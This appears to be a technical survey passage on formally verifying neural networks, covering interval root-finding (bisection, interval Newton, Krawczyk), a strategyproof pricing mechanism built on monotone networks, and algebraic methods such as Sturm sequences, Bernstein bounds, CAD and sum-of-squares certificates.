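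Subdivision can be much faster than a fixed grid. On three polynomial metrics from the same study, Preciado's adaptive method needed 47 to 121 boxes and at most about 0.12 seconds, while the grid took about three seconds, though the two methods proved slightly different inequalities. A second experiment used subdivision on six-unit tanh networks for a power system with two generators. With a limit of 8,191 boxes, all 20 networks from the main training method passed on a square extending 0.25 in each direction from the resting state, but none passed when the square extended 0.5 or 0.75. Raising the limit to 65,535 boxes, without retraining, verified two of the networks on the 0.5 square, which shows that the box limit had caused their earlier failures, not a fault in the metric.

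For learned Lyapunov functions, the neighbourhood of the resting state again needs a separate argument. In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026), the network's design guarantees that the function is positive everywhere except at that state. The decrease condition must still be checked, and its margin shrinks to zero near the resting state. An analytic bound proves the condition in a small neighbourhood, much as Taylor's theorem did for d, while dReal or α-β-CROWN checks the rest. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) splits the proof similarly for a neural controller that keeps an iron ball levitating at a chosen height. dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions on its assigned domain. Near the resting state, the proof relies on the linearised system, which is stable because all its eigenvalues have real parts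 of at most −7.47.

Interval branch and bound also works without dReal. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) uses it to verify the inner part of a region from which a controlled system should reach its target. Explicit formulas define this inner part, so the proof does not cover the whole learned region. The program discards a cell if interval arithmetic shows that the cell lies outside the set under test or contains no violation. It computes two lower bounds for the quadratic function that defines the set and keeps the larger, which reduces the dependency effect with little extra computation. It rounds the result of every operation outward by two units in the last place.

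## Certifying where a learned function crosses zero

Repeated halving can run forever where a function touches zero without crossing it, as g does at x = 2. A crossing is easier to certify because a program can prove that the function is negative on one side and positive on the other. Crossings matter wherever a system compares a learned score with a threshold, because the decision changes where the score minus the threshold crosses zero.

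### Bisection with proved signs

Bisection starts from a bracket, which is an interval where a continuous function F has opposite signs at the two ends. It evaluates F at the midpoint, keeps the half where F has opposite signs at the ends, and repeats. After n steps the bracket is 2ⁿ times narrower. To prove that the bracket contains only one root, a program bounds the derivative F′ over the bracket and checks that the range between the bounds excludes zero.

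A program must determine each sign from an enclosure of F computed with outward rounding. Mascarenhas (2021), in *Root finding with interval arithmetic*, notes that an enclosure of F at a single point is usually much narrower than one over an interval. Only rounding widens the point enclosure, so the sign test normally fails only very close to a root. Enclosing F′ over a whole bracket is harder because of the dependency effect. If F is already known to be strictly monotone, a program can skip that step, because the bracket contains exactly one root if F has opposite signs at its ends and none if the signs are equal.

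The function F(u) = tanh(u) − 0.5 has exactly one root on [0, 1], because it goes from −0.5 to about 0.262 and its derivative, 1 − tanh²(u), stays between about 0.42 and 1. Four bisection steps narrow the bracket to [0.5, 1], [0.5, 0.75], [0.5, 0.625] and then [0.5, 0.5625]. The root is ln(3)/2, or about 0.5493.

### Interval Newton

Newton's method usually needs far fewer steps. From a point m it moves to m − F(m)/F′(m), the point where the tangent at m meets zero. But this gives no bound on the error, and the new point may even lie outside the bracket. The interval version divides by an enclosure of the derivative over the whole bracket I:

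N(I) = m − F(m)/F′(I)

For the tanh example, m = 0.5, F(m) ≈ −0.0379 and F′(I) ≈ [0.42, 1]. The quotient −F(m)/F′(I) ranges from about 0.038 to 0.090, so N(I) is about [0.538, 0.590]. This bracket, after one step, is slightly narrower than the one from four halvings. A second step narrows it to about [0.5488, 0.5496], and a third to just under 10⁻⁷ wide, which takes 24 halvings by bisection.

No root in I can lie outside N(I). If r is a root, the mean value theorem gives a point ξ between m and r with

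0 = F(r) = F(m) + F′(ξ)·(r − m).

Solving for r gives r = m − F(m)/F′(ξ), and F′(ξ) is in F′(I), so r is in N(I). *A note on non-inclusion "interval" root solvers* (2018) explains that the derivative has to be enclosed over the whole interval because nobody knows in advance where r is.

It follows that I contains no root if N(I) and I do not overlap. If N(I) lies strictly inside I, then I contains exactly one root. Suppose instead that F′ is positive on I and F is negative throughout I, including at its right end b. For some ξ between m and b, F(b) = F(m) + F′(ξ)·(b − m). Since F(b) < 0, b is less than m − F(m)/F′(ξ), so N(I) extends beyond b, which contradicts the assumption. The other cases are similar. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) adds that, for a monotone function with one root in the interval, the number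 of correct digits eventually doubles at each step.

Only the final bounds need proof, so Mascarenhas recommends using ordinary floating-point arithmetic to choose promising points and interval arithmetic to check the signs there. A poor guess then slows the search but cannot produce a false result.

### The Krawczyk test for several equations

A system of n equations in n unknowns has no single sign to test at the ends of a bracket. The Krawczyk test takes a box I, a point x inside it and a fixed matrix Y, and computes

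K(I) = x − Y·F(x) + (1 − Y·F′(I))·(I − x),

where F′(I) encloses the matrix of derivatives and 1 is the identity matrix. The best choice for Y is close to the inverse of the derivative matrix at x. If K(I) lies inside I, the box contains a root. For real unknowns, there is exactly one if the norm of 1 − Y·F′(I) is also below 1.

The test works because K(I) encloses every value of u − Y·F(u) for u in I. When K(I) lies inside I, this continuous map sends I into itself, so it has a fixed point in I. At that point Y·F(u) = 0, and since Y is invertible, F(u) = 0. As a one-variable example, for tanh(u) − 0.5 on [0.5, 0.6], x = 0.55 and Y = 4/3 give K(I) ≈ [0.5467, 0.5519]. This lies inside [0.5, 0.6], which proves that the interval contains a root.

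Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, built this test into software that checks approximate solutions. They used it to certify 3,264 distinct real solutions of a geometric system known to have at most 3,264 complex solutions, so they had found them all. When their program returns "not certified", a solution may still exist nearby. *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) applies the test to nine equations from a counterexample in reinforcement-learning theory. The box extends 10⁻³⁰ in each direction from the approximate solution, K(I) extends less than 10⁻⁴¹ from its own centre, and the box contains exactly one solution.

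The test requires as many equations as unknowns. It does not apply directly to a learned function with two inputs and one output, which usually equals zero along a whole curve. Fixing all inputs but one reduces the problem to finding a root on an interval.

### A payment defined as a root

Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, use a root of a learned function to set a price. A provider with limited resources, such as processors or charging points for electric vehicles, must accept or reject each task as soon as it arrives. Each task's owner reports its value, its duration and how many units of each resource it needs, and may lie to get the task accepted or to pay less. The aim is a strategyproof mechanism, a rule for acceptance and payment under which no owner can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

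By a known result from auction theory, two conditions are together sufficient for truthful reporting. First, acceptance must be monotone, meaning that raising the reported value, or lowering the duration or demand, never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Second, an accepted owner must pay the critical value, which is the lowest value the rule would have accepted with everything else unchanged. Suppose this is 6. An owner who values the task at 8 pays 6 and cannot lower the payment by reporting 7, because the payment does not depend on the reported value. An owner who values the task at 5 could get it accepted by reporting 7, but would then pay 6 for something worth 5.

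The network estimates how much more total value the provider can expect from accepting the task than from rejecting it. Let u be the reported value divided by the largest permitted value, v_max, and let F(u) be the network's output with all other inputs fixed. When F(u) ≥ 0, the estimated value of accepting is at least as much as that of rejecting. The critical value is therefore v_max·u*, where u* is the smallest u in [0, 1] with F(u) ≥ 0. If F is negative at 0 and nonnegative at 1, u* is a root of F.

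### A network that is monotone by construction

The design starts from Joseph Sill's 1997 min-max network, which computes several groups of linear functions, takes the maximum within each group and then takes the minimum across groups. If every weight is nonnegative, each linear function is nondecreasing, and so are their maxima and minima. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (Igel, 2023) explains that an ordinary ReLU network with nonnegative weights is also monotone but can only represent convex functions. It cannot closely approximate a curve that flattens out, such as √x. Combining maxima with minima removes this restriction.

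The hard maxima and minima make training difficult. At any input, a single linear function determines the output and the gradient for all the others is zero, so many of them may never come into use. Igel replaces the maximum of z₁, …, zₙ with the smooth function

(1/β)·ln(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₙ)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/β. A mirror-image formula replaces the minimum. Both are increasing in every argument, so the network stays monotone while every linear function contributes to the output.

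Dehghan and colleagues use six groups of six linear functions. Each weight on a reported quantity is the exponential of an unrestricted stored number, so it stays positive throughout training. Duration and demand should lower the output, so the network receives 1 minus their scaled values. The time and current resource use can raise or lower the output, because the owner does not report them. The last steps apply tanh, multiply by a positive number, add a constant and clip the result to fixed limits, none of which reverses the order of two outputs. F is therefore nondecreasing for every setting of the weights, and no solver is needed to prove it. It is strictly increasing except where it is clipped, and neither clipping limit is zero, so F has at most one root.

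The alternative is to prove monotonicity after training. Igel describes a method that trains an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty for decreasing outputs, checks that the network is monotonic with a mixed-integer solver, and repeats the training with a stronger penalty if the check fails. The check is needed because the penalty acts only on the inputs sampled in training.

### Why the smooth network has no formula for its root

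The root of a hard min-max network can be calculated directly, without a search. Suppose each function in each group has the form a + w·u, with its own a and w > 0. It reaches a level L at u = (L − a)/w. As u increases, a group's maximum reaches L as soon as one of its functions does, and the minimum across groups reaches L only when every group has. The root is therefore the largest, across all groups, of each group's smallest (L − a)/w.

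Take two groups, one with the functions u and 2u and the other with u + 0.1 and 0.5u + 0.2, and let L = 0.5. The first group reaches 0.5 at u = 0.25 and the second at u = 0.4, so the hard network reaches it at u = 0.4. In the smooth version with β = 1, the same question becomes

1/(e^u + e^(2u)) + 1/(e^(u+0.1) + e^(0.5u+0.2)) = e^(−0.5).

The unknown u now appears in four exponents, and in general no formula solves for it. A numerical search gives u ≈ 0.372. Combining the formula for the hard network with Igel's error bounds could give a rough bracket for the smooth network's zero, but Dehghan and colleagues start from the full interval [0, 1].

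### Searching for the payment

The network is evaluated with Arb (Johansson, 2016), a library for ball arithmetic, which is a form of interval arithmetic that stores each number as a midpoint and a radius. The midpoint can have as many digits as necessary, but the radius needs only a few, so at high precision the bounds add little computing time. Arb reads the stored weights exactly and rounds outward after each operation, so the final ball contains the exact value of F(u).

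Each evaluation has three possible outcomes:

- The whole ball lies below zero, as [−0.03, −0.01] does. This proves that the network rejects the value u.
- The lower end is at least zero, as in [0.01, 0.03]. This proves that the network accepts u.
- The lower end is negative and the upper end is not, as in [−0.01, 0.02]. The sign is unresolved.

A ball whose upper end is exactly 0 does not prove rejection, because the network accepts when F(u) = 0.

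The program first rejects any task that needs more than the free resources or the remaining time. It then evaluates F(0) and F(1) at 64-bit precision. If F(1) is negative, no permitted value would be accepted, and the program rejects the task. If F(0) is at least zero, the critical value is zero. Otherwise [0, 1] brackets the crossing, and bisection narrows the interval until its width times v_max is at most 10⁻⁶. When v_max is 24, this takes 25 halvings, since 24/2²⁵ is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. If the program cannot determine a sign, it restarts the search with 128 bits and then, if necessary, 256.

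The program may also try an interval Newton step. It uses the result only if the derivative enclosure is strictly positive, the new bracket is at most half as wide as the old one, and fresh evaluations prove the signs at the new bracket's ends. If any of these conditions fails, it halves the bracket as usual. Newton steps can save time, but the proof still depends on the signs at the bracket's ends.

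### Keeping the thresholds in order

The upper end of the final bracket is a proved upper bound on the critical value, but charging that amount could let an owner pay slightly less by overstating a task's demands. A more demanding task has a critical value at least as high as an easier one, but their upper bounds can be in the opposite order. Dehghan and colleagues illustrate this with an exaggerated tolerance of 0.01. Two tasks that differ only in duration, two time slots and three, have critical values of 5.000 and 5.004, but the searches return upper bounds of 5.010 and 5.004. The owner of the shorter task could then claim three slots and pay 0.006 less.

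To prevent this, the program adds a correction to the upper bound p:

q = p + τ·(duration − 1 + total number of resource units), where τ is the tolerance.

It rounds q up to the next number the computer can store and limits it to v_max. In the example, both tasks need one unit of a resource, so the corrections are 0.02 and 0.03, and the amounts become 5.030 and 5.034, which are in the right order. This holds in general. The more demanding task's upper bound is at least its critical value, which is at least the easier task's critical value. The easier task's critical value is at least its upper bound minus τ, so the more demanding task's upper bound is at most τ below the easier task's. The more demanding task's correction is larger by at least τ, which makes up the difference. Rounding up and applying the limit cannot reverse the order.

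The mechanism accepts a task exactly when its reported value is at least q, and charges q. It may reject a task that the network would narrowly accept, but acceptance and payment always use the same threshold. On the main benchmark, where values go up to 24, q exceeds the network's exact threshold by at most about 0.00002.

Dehghan and colleagues prove that this mechanism is strategyproof for every setting of the weights, and that truthful owners never lose by taking part. The theorem assumes that durations and demands are whole numbers, that owners cannot misreport when they arrive, and that an owner who understates a task's duration or demand gets no value from it. It also assumes that the search succeeds for every task that fits the available capacity.

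The published experiments charged the upper end of the bracket without the correction for duration and demand, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly, but the same inequalities show that an owner could have gained at most 10⁻⁶ by lying. On the main benchmark, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on total value, compared with 93.8% for a linear rule whose threshold takes one division to compute. The linear rule did better than the network on two of the other four benchmarks.

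### When the search returns no answer

If 256 bits still leave a sign unresolved, the program returns an "unresolved" error and does not fall back on ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Whenever F(u) is not zero, raising the precision will eventually determine its sign, but the precision needed can be very large. Johansson gives the example of sin(π + e^(−10000)), which is about −10⁻⁴³⁴³. If Arb starts at 64 bits and doubles the precision each time, the first eight balls it computes contain zero. The ninth, at 16,384 bits, determines the sign.

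When F(u) is exactly zero, the ball may contain negative numbers at every precision, as in the exact-zero problem for smooth networks. For example, if the root is exactly 0.5, the first midpoint can cause an error. Testing a point slightly to one side would avoid this, because F has only one root. This doesn't work if F(1) = 0, where the network accepts only the highest permitted value. If the ball extends below zero at every precision, it can't be used to tell this case from one in which the network rejects every value.

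A proved bracket gives less information than an exact root. A bracket from 5.9999996 to 6.0000003 cannot show whether the threshold is exactly 6, or whether two tasks have equal thresholds. If a specification required the threshold to be at most 6 and it was exactly 6, narrowing the bracket might never prove that the specification holds. The allocation mechanism does not need the exact threshold, because it can use a slightly higher number for both acceptance and payment.

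The safe end of a bracket depends on the application. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) also uses bisection on learned monotone functions to scale a point down until it satisfies a set of constraints. It returns the lower end of the bracket because rounding the scale up could violate a constraint.

### Finding every root without monotonicity

When a function is not monotone, bisection finds only one root, which may not be the lowest. Suppose a learned acceptance function on [0, 1] is negative up to 0.2, positive up to 0.4, negative up to 0.9 and positive after that. The function is negative at the first midpoint, 0.5, so bisection continues in [0.5, 1] and finds the root at 0.9. With v_max = 24, this gives a critical value of 21.6, although the lowest accepted value is 4.8.

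Finding the right root would not make the mechanism strategyproof either. An owner with a value of 12 would be rejected for reporting it truthfully, but could report 6, be accepted and pay only 4.8. Dehghan and colleagues searched for profitable lies in two networks without the full monotone design. At the worst point in training, they found one in 43% of the situations they checked for an unconstrained network, and in 29% for a network that was monotone only in the reported value.

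To find every root, a program has to account for the whole interval. Mascarenhas uses a branch and bound method that discards a piece if the enclosure of F excludes zero, switches to the simpler method for monotone functions if the enclosure of F′ excludes zero, and otherwise shrinks or splits the piece. Interval Newton can do the splitting, because dividing by an interval that contains zero gives two separate ranges. He also allows replacing the derivative with the slope between m and each other point u, (F(u) − F(m))/(u − m), which suits functions with kinks.

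For example, f(x) − 0.5 has two roots on [0, 2], although it is negative at both ends. At the midpoint, x = 1, its value is 0.75, and all slopes from that point lie in [−1, 1]. Dividing 0.75 by this interval gives (−∞, −0.75] and [0.75, ∞). Subtracting these ranges from 1 shows, in one step, that any roots within [0, 2] must lie in [0, 0.25] or [1.75, 2]. Each of these intervals lies in a single linear region and contains one root, at 0.25 in the first and 1.75 in the second.

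*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar search to find the earliest time at which any of several functions reaches zero. Its algorithm drops functions that have no root in the current interval, computes a root once the interval Newton method proves it is unique, and halves the interval for the remaining functions.

Monotonicity is even more useful when a function has many inputs. A nondecreasing function takes its lowest value on a box at the corner where every input is smallest, and its highest at the opposite corner, so two evaluations give its exact range on the box, with no dependency effect. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this kind of structure to check barrier certificates. They assume that the system preserves the order of states and that any state above an unsafe state is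 also unsafe. If such a system is safe, a monotone certificate exists, and a finite number of checks at cell boundaries can verify it. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables, far too many for a dense grid.

Multiple roots, where the derivative is also zero, remain difficult even with a single input. The function (tanh(u) − 0.5)² touches zero at 0.5493 without changing sign, and every enclosure of its derivative around that point contains zero. Adding 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the function would remove the root, and subtracting it would split the root in two. Enclosures wider than this difference cannot distinguish the three cases. Mascarenhas therefore stops at a chosen interval width and reports any unresolved interval as a possible cluster of roots. For polynomials, exact algebra can count the distinct roots in an interval, including those where the polynomial only touches zero.

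## Algebraic methods for polynomial networks

If every hidden neuron squares its input, the network is a polynomial. Tarski's theorem guarantees a complete exact procedure for verifying such a network, and several practical methods use the same algebra. Some can settle cases where a function touches zero without crossing it, which repeated halving cannot.

### From squared neurons to one polynomial

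A neuron that squares a weighted sum of degree-k polynomials outputs a polynomial of degree up to 2k. The degree can therefore double with each hidden layer, reaching 2ˢ after s layers. It is lower if the highest powers cancel, as in (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1.

A network with two hidden layers of one neuron each serves as an example:

p(x) = (x² − 2)² − 1 = x⁴ − 4x² + 3

On [0, 2], p falls from 3 through zero at x = 1 to its minimum of −1 at x = √2, then rises through zero at x = √3 back to 3. Its true range is [−1, 3].

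Multiplying out a larger network can take a lot of computation. With five inputs, a polynomial of degree 8 (three hidden layers) has up to 1,287 terms, and one of degree 64 (six layers) has up to about 11 million. Expansion helps only with methods that use all the coefficients together, and it loosens the bounds from plain interval arithmetic. In the original form of p, x occurs only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range if it treats squares as nonnegative. In the expanded form, x occurs twice, and the dependency effect widens the result to [−13, 19].

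### Counting roots with a Sturm sequence

In 1829 Jacques Sturm found a way to count the distinct real roots of a polynomial in an interval without computing them. His sequence starts with the polynomial and its derivative. To get each later entry, divide the second-to-last entry by the last one and reverse the sign of the remainder. For p = x⁴ − 4x² + 3, dividing p by its derivative 4x³ − 8x leaves −2x² + 3, so the third entry is 2x² − 3. Two more divisions give 2x and 3.

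| Entry | Value at 0 | Value at 1.5 | Value at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | −0.9375 | 3 |
| 4x³ − 8x | 0 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 2x² − 3 | −3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2x | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sign changes, ignoring zeros | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The number of distinct roots greater than a and at most b is the number of sign changes at a minus the number at b. Since 0 is not a root, p has 2 − 0 = 2 roots in [0, 2]. The middle column shows that one lies between 0 and 1.5 and the other between 1.5 and 2.

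The count works because it changes only at roots of p. When x increases past a root of p, p and its derivative go from opposite signs to equal signs, which removes one sign change. At a root of a later entry, the two neighboring entries have opposite signs, so the three contain one sign change both before and after the root.

Sturm's method also handles a polynomial that touches zero without crossing it. To prove that p never falls below −1 on the interval, take p + 1 = (x² − 2)². Its Sturm sequence is x⁴ − 4x² + 4, 4x³ − 8x, 2x² − 4, which ends there because the next remainder is zero. The signs are (+, 0, −) at 0 and (+, +, +) at 2, so p + 1 has exactly one distinct root in the interval. Since p + 1 is positive at both ends and could change sign only at that root, it is never negative on the interval.

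All the coefficients are fractions, so a program can carry out every step without rounding. It can also represent an irrational root exactly, for example as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2". Most programs isolate roots with faster tests based on Descartes' rule of signs, which can handle degrees above 1,000. Both approaches need a polynomial in one variable, so they apply directly to a network with several inputs only when all inputs but one are fixed.

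### Bernstein coefficients

Bernstein coefficients enclose the range of a polynomial, and the method extends to several inputs. On [0, 2], any polynomial of degree at most 4 is a combination of five basis polynomials,

Bᵢ(x) = C(4, i)·(x/2)ⁱ·(1 − x/2)⁴⁻ⁱ, for i = 0 to 4,

where C(4, i) is a binomial coefficient. For p the coefficients are 3, 3, 1/3, −5 and 3. At every x in the interval, the basis polynomials are nonnegative and sum to 1, so p(x) is a weighted average of these five numbers. Its range must therefore lie in [−5, 3]. The upper end is exact, because the first and last coefficients are always the values at the ends of the interval.

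Splitting the interval tightens the enclosure. De Casteljau's algorithm computes the coefficients on both halves by repeatedly averaging neighbours. Starting from the row 3, 3, 1/3, −5, 3, the averages are 3, 5/3, −7/3, −1, and further averaging gives the rows 7/3, −1/3, −5/3, then 1, −1, then 0. The first numbers of all five rows, from top to bottom, are the coefficients on [0, 1], and the last numbers, from bottom to top, are those on [1, 2].

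| Piece | Bernstein coefficients | Enclosure | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 3, 3, 1/3, −5, 3 | [−5, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| [0, 1] | 3, 3, 7/3, 1, 0 | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| [1, 2] | 0, −1, −5/3, −1, 3 | [−1.667, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| [1, 1.5] | 0, −1/2, −11/12, −9/8, −15/16 | [−1.125, 0] | [−1, 0] |
| [1.5, 2] | −15/16, −3/4, −1/6, 1, 3 | [−0.9375, 3] | [−0.9375, 3] |

Two splits raise the lower bound from −5 to −1.125. If the coefficients never change sign, there is no root inside the piece, and if they change sign once, as on [1.5, 2], there is exactly one.

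However, subdivision at midpoints never proves that p ≥ −1. The minimum is at √2, which is irrational and so always lies strictly inside some piece. At that point, every weight in the average is positive, so the smallest coefficient must be below −1. In *PolyARBerNN*, Fatnassi and Shoukry (2022) note that a Bernstein library for the theorem prover PVS is likewise incomplete for non-strict inequalities.

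Fatnassi and Shoukry's solver uses Bernstein bounds to discard regions where a polynomial keeps one sign. It also bounds each polynomial with simpler convex quadratics, and a neural network chooses which bound to try or whether to split the region. A bad choice slows the solver but cannot cause a wrong answer, because a complete solver decides the small regions that remain. They report a hundredfold speedup over PVS and two general solvers, Z3 and Yices.

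In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) use a different bound in a branch-and-bound search. They add α(x − l)(x − u) to the function on an interval [l, u]. This term is never positive on the interval, so the sum is a valid lower bound, and a large enough α makes the sum convex and easy to minimise. For p on [0, 2], α = 4 is large enough and gives a lower bound of about −4.56. After a split at x = 1, recomputing α for each half gives the exact minima, 0 and −1. Their program computes α only once per query to save time, and keeping α = 4 would give a looser bound of about −1.98 on [1, 2].

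Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers built from products of linear functions. For degree-2 networks on CIFAR-10 images, it took about one second per image, while the general solver Gurobi took 88 to 328 seconds. It did less well on a degree-4 network with a larger permitted change to the image. It proved the classification stable for 16.5% of images, and its search for counterexamples showed that at most 30.5% could be stable. They acknowledge that the method does not scale to high degrees.

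A verifier can also apply Bernstein bounds to each neuron separately, without expanding the network. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) studies networks in which each activation is a polynomial with learned Bernstein coefficients. It computes inner and outer approximations of the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. If the given outputs are the negative ones, the network is negative on the whole inner set and nonnegative everywhere outside the outer set. The paper applies this method to polynomial substitutes for a simulated running robot and for a small language model, TinyBERT. The guarantees cover the substitutes, and only experiments connect these to the original systems.

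### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

For several inputs, a complete method has to account for the whole region, including places where a polynomial touches zero. Consider a network with two inputs and three squaring neurons:

q(x, y) = 1.5x² + 1.5y² − 0.5(x + y)² = x² − xy + y²

Suppose q is meant to be a Lyapunov function, so it must be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. The negative output weight leaves the sign of q unclear, and interval arithmetic on the square [−1, 1]² bounds q only to [−2, 3].

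Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975, divides the input space into finitely many cells on which every polynomial in the query keeps one sign. For q it works as follows:

1. **Projection.** It eliminates y by finding where the number of roots in y can change. As a quadratic in y, q has the discriminant x² − 4x² = −3x², which is zero only at x = 0.
2. **Choosing samples.** The point 0 divides the x-axis into x < 0, x = 0 and x > 0. The method takes one sample from each part, such as −1, 0 and 1.
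3. **Lifting.** It substitutes each sample into q and isolates the roots in y. At x = −1 and x = 1, q has no real root and is positive. At x = 0 it becomes y², which is zero at y = 0 and positive on either side.

This produces five cells. One is the origin, where q is zero, and q is positive on the other four. The proof covers the whole plane, including the neighbourhood of the resting state that the numerical checks of Lyapunov functions had to exclude.

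With several polynomials, the projection must also find where two of them share a root. With more inputs, it eliminates variables one at a time until one remains. CAD decides every query made of polynomial equations and inequalities, including strict ones, so it is complete. In practice it fails by running out of time or memory, because its use of both grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

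In *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) wrote the exact output range of an ACAS Xu network as a single formula for quantifier elimination. Existing solvers could not process the formula, even though the network is piecewise linear. They then computed ranges layer by layer on small input regions, where most neurons stay in one phase and need no case distinction.

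### NLSAT: using the decomposition only for conflicts

A solver can often answer a query without building all the cells. *Solving Non-Linear Arithmetic* (Jovanovic and de Moura, 2012) presents NLSAT, an algorithm that searches for a solution directly and uses the projection step from CAD only when the search fails. Z3 includes an implementation.

NLSAT assigns values to the variables one at a time. After each choice, it works out which values of the next variable satisfy the constraints. If there are none, it computes a cell around the values already chosen in which the same conflict occurs, and excludes the whole cell from the search.

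In *clauseSMT*, Wang (2024) gives the example y² + x + 1 ≤ 0. If the solver tries x = 2, the constraint becomes y² ≤ −3, which is impossible. The number of real roots of y² + x + 1 in y changes only at x = −1, so the same conflict occurs for every x > −1. The solver excludes all these values at once and tries x = −2, where y = 0 is a solution.

For the query "is q(x, y) < 0 for some x and y?", NLSAT tries x = 1 and excludes all positive x, tries x = −1 and excludes all negative x, then tries x = 0, which fails because it would require y² < 0. This rules out every x, so the answer is no. Like CAD, NLSAT is complete, and it can be much faster when a solution exists or when a few conflicts exclude the whole space. In bad cases it may still have to examine a very large number of cells.

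When a query contains "or", a solver can run into avoidable conflicts by choosing a poor alternative early. Suppose one condition allows y in [−4, −2] or [2, 4], and another allows y in [−6, −5] or [1, 5]. A solver that commits to the first interval of each finds a contradiction, although every y in [2, 4] satisfies both conditions. Wang's solver avoids this by combining the alternatives within each condition before choosing among them. On a standard collection, it solved more queries that have solutions than Z3, CVC5 or Yices did.

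### Sum-of-squares certificates

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative. For the two-input example,

q(x, y) = (x − y/2)² + (3/4)y².

Multiplying out the right-hand side verifies this identity. The identity also shows that q is zero only at the origin, where both squares are zero.

A program can search for such a certificate by writing the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the inputs and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some valid Q has no negative eigenvalue. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that numerical solvers can handle efficiently. For q, with z = (x, y), Q has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 1/2 and 3/2.

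Certificates can also use the limits of the input region. Since x(2 − x) is nonnegative on [0, 2], multiplying it by a square gives another nonnegative term. Two identities then prove both limits of the range of p:

p(x) + 1 = (x² − 2)²

3 − p(x) = x²(2 − x)² + 2x²·x(2 − x)

The first holds for every real x and proves p ≥ −1, which Bernstein subdivision could not do. The second proves p ≤ 3 on [0, 2]. p attains these bounds at x = √2 and x = 0, so its range on [0, 2] is exactly [−1, 3].

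A polynomial may be nonnegative everywhere even if the search for a certificate fails. Theodore Motzkin showed in 1967 that x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative but is not a sum of squares. Mihai Putinar's theorem from 1993 guarantees that every polynomial that is strictly positive on a box has a certificate that uses the box limits, but its squares may need a very high degree. A polynomial that touches zero on the box may have no such certificate.

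Another difficulty is that the numerical solver returns only an approximate Q. If the polynomial has a positive margin, a program can usually round Q to fractions and absorb the small mismatch. If the polynomial reaches exactly zero, there is no margin to absorb it, and even a tiny error can give Q a negative eigenvalue. The method is therefore sound if the program checks the final identity exactly, but it is incomplete and needs a separate search for violating inputs.

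### Distance to the decision boundary

Some applications require the distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's decision changes. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) expresses the problem of finding this distance as a system of polynomial equations. Let ξ be a test input and B(x) the difference between the scores of two classes, so that the decision boundary is the set where B is zero. The classification is stable within distance ε of ξ if the nearest boundary point is more than ε away.

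At a smooth point x of the boundary that is nearest to ξ, the straight line from ξ meets the boundary at a right angle. In equations, for some number λ,

B(x) = 0 and x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0,

where ∇B is the vector of slopes of B. With n inputs this is n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns. Its solutions are the critical points of the distance, which include the nearest point but usually others too. For the circle x² + y² = 1 and ξ = (2, 0), they are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at distances 1 and 3, so the margin is 1. For p, which has one input, every root is a critical point. From ξ = 0.5, the nearest of the four is x = 1, so the sign of p cannot change within a distance of 0.5.

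With more than two classes, it is enough to solve these equations for the predicted class against each other class, ignoring the remaining scores. If a third class had a higher score than the predicted class at the nearest point found, their scores would be equal somewhere on the line between ξ and that point, and so nearer to ξ.

#### The Euclidean distance degree

The Euclidean distance (ED) degree of a boundary is the number of critical points, including those with complex coordinates, of the squared distance from a typical point ξ to the boundary. It measures the algebraic complexity of computing the distance exactly. A circle has ED degree 2, a parabola 3, and other ellipses and hyperbolas 4.

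Alexandr and colleagues derive formulas that hold for all weights outside an exceptional set of measure zero. A network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h neurons and activation zᵈ has ED degree

d·(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹), where m is the smaller of n and h.

This is only 2m for squared neurons. For cubed neurons it is 3(2ᵐ − 1), which is 21 for m = 3 and 45 for m = 4. With s hidden layers, each at least as wide as the input, the same formula applies with n in place of m and the total degree D = dˢ in place of d. Narrower layers reduce the number, as their computed examples show. The last column gives the formula's value for full-width layers.

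| Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation | Total degree | ED degree | With full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | Square | 4 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | Square | 4 | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | Square | 4 | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | Square | 4 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | Square | 8 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | Square | 8 | 328 | 456 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | Cube | 9 | 81 | 657 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | Cube | 9 | 333 | 657 |

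Placing the narrow layer first lowers the ED degree most. When the first hidden layer has 2 neurons and the second has 3, all with cubic activation, the output depends on only two combinations of the three inputs, and the ED degree is 81 instead of 333.

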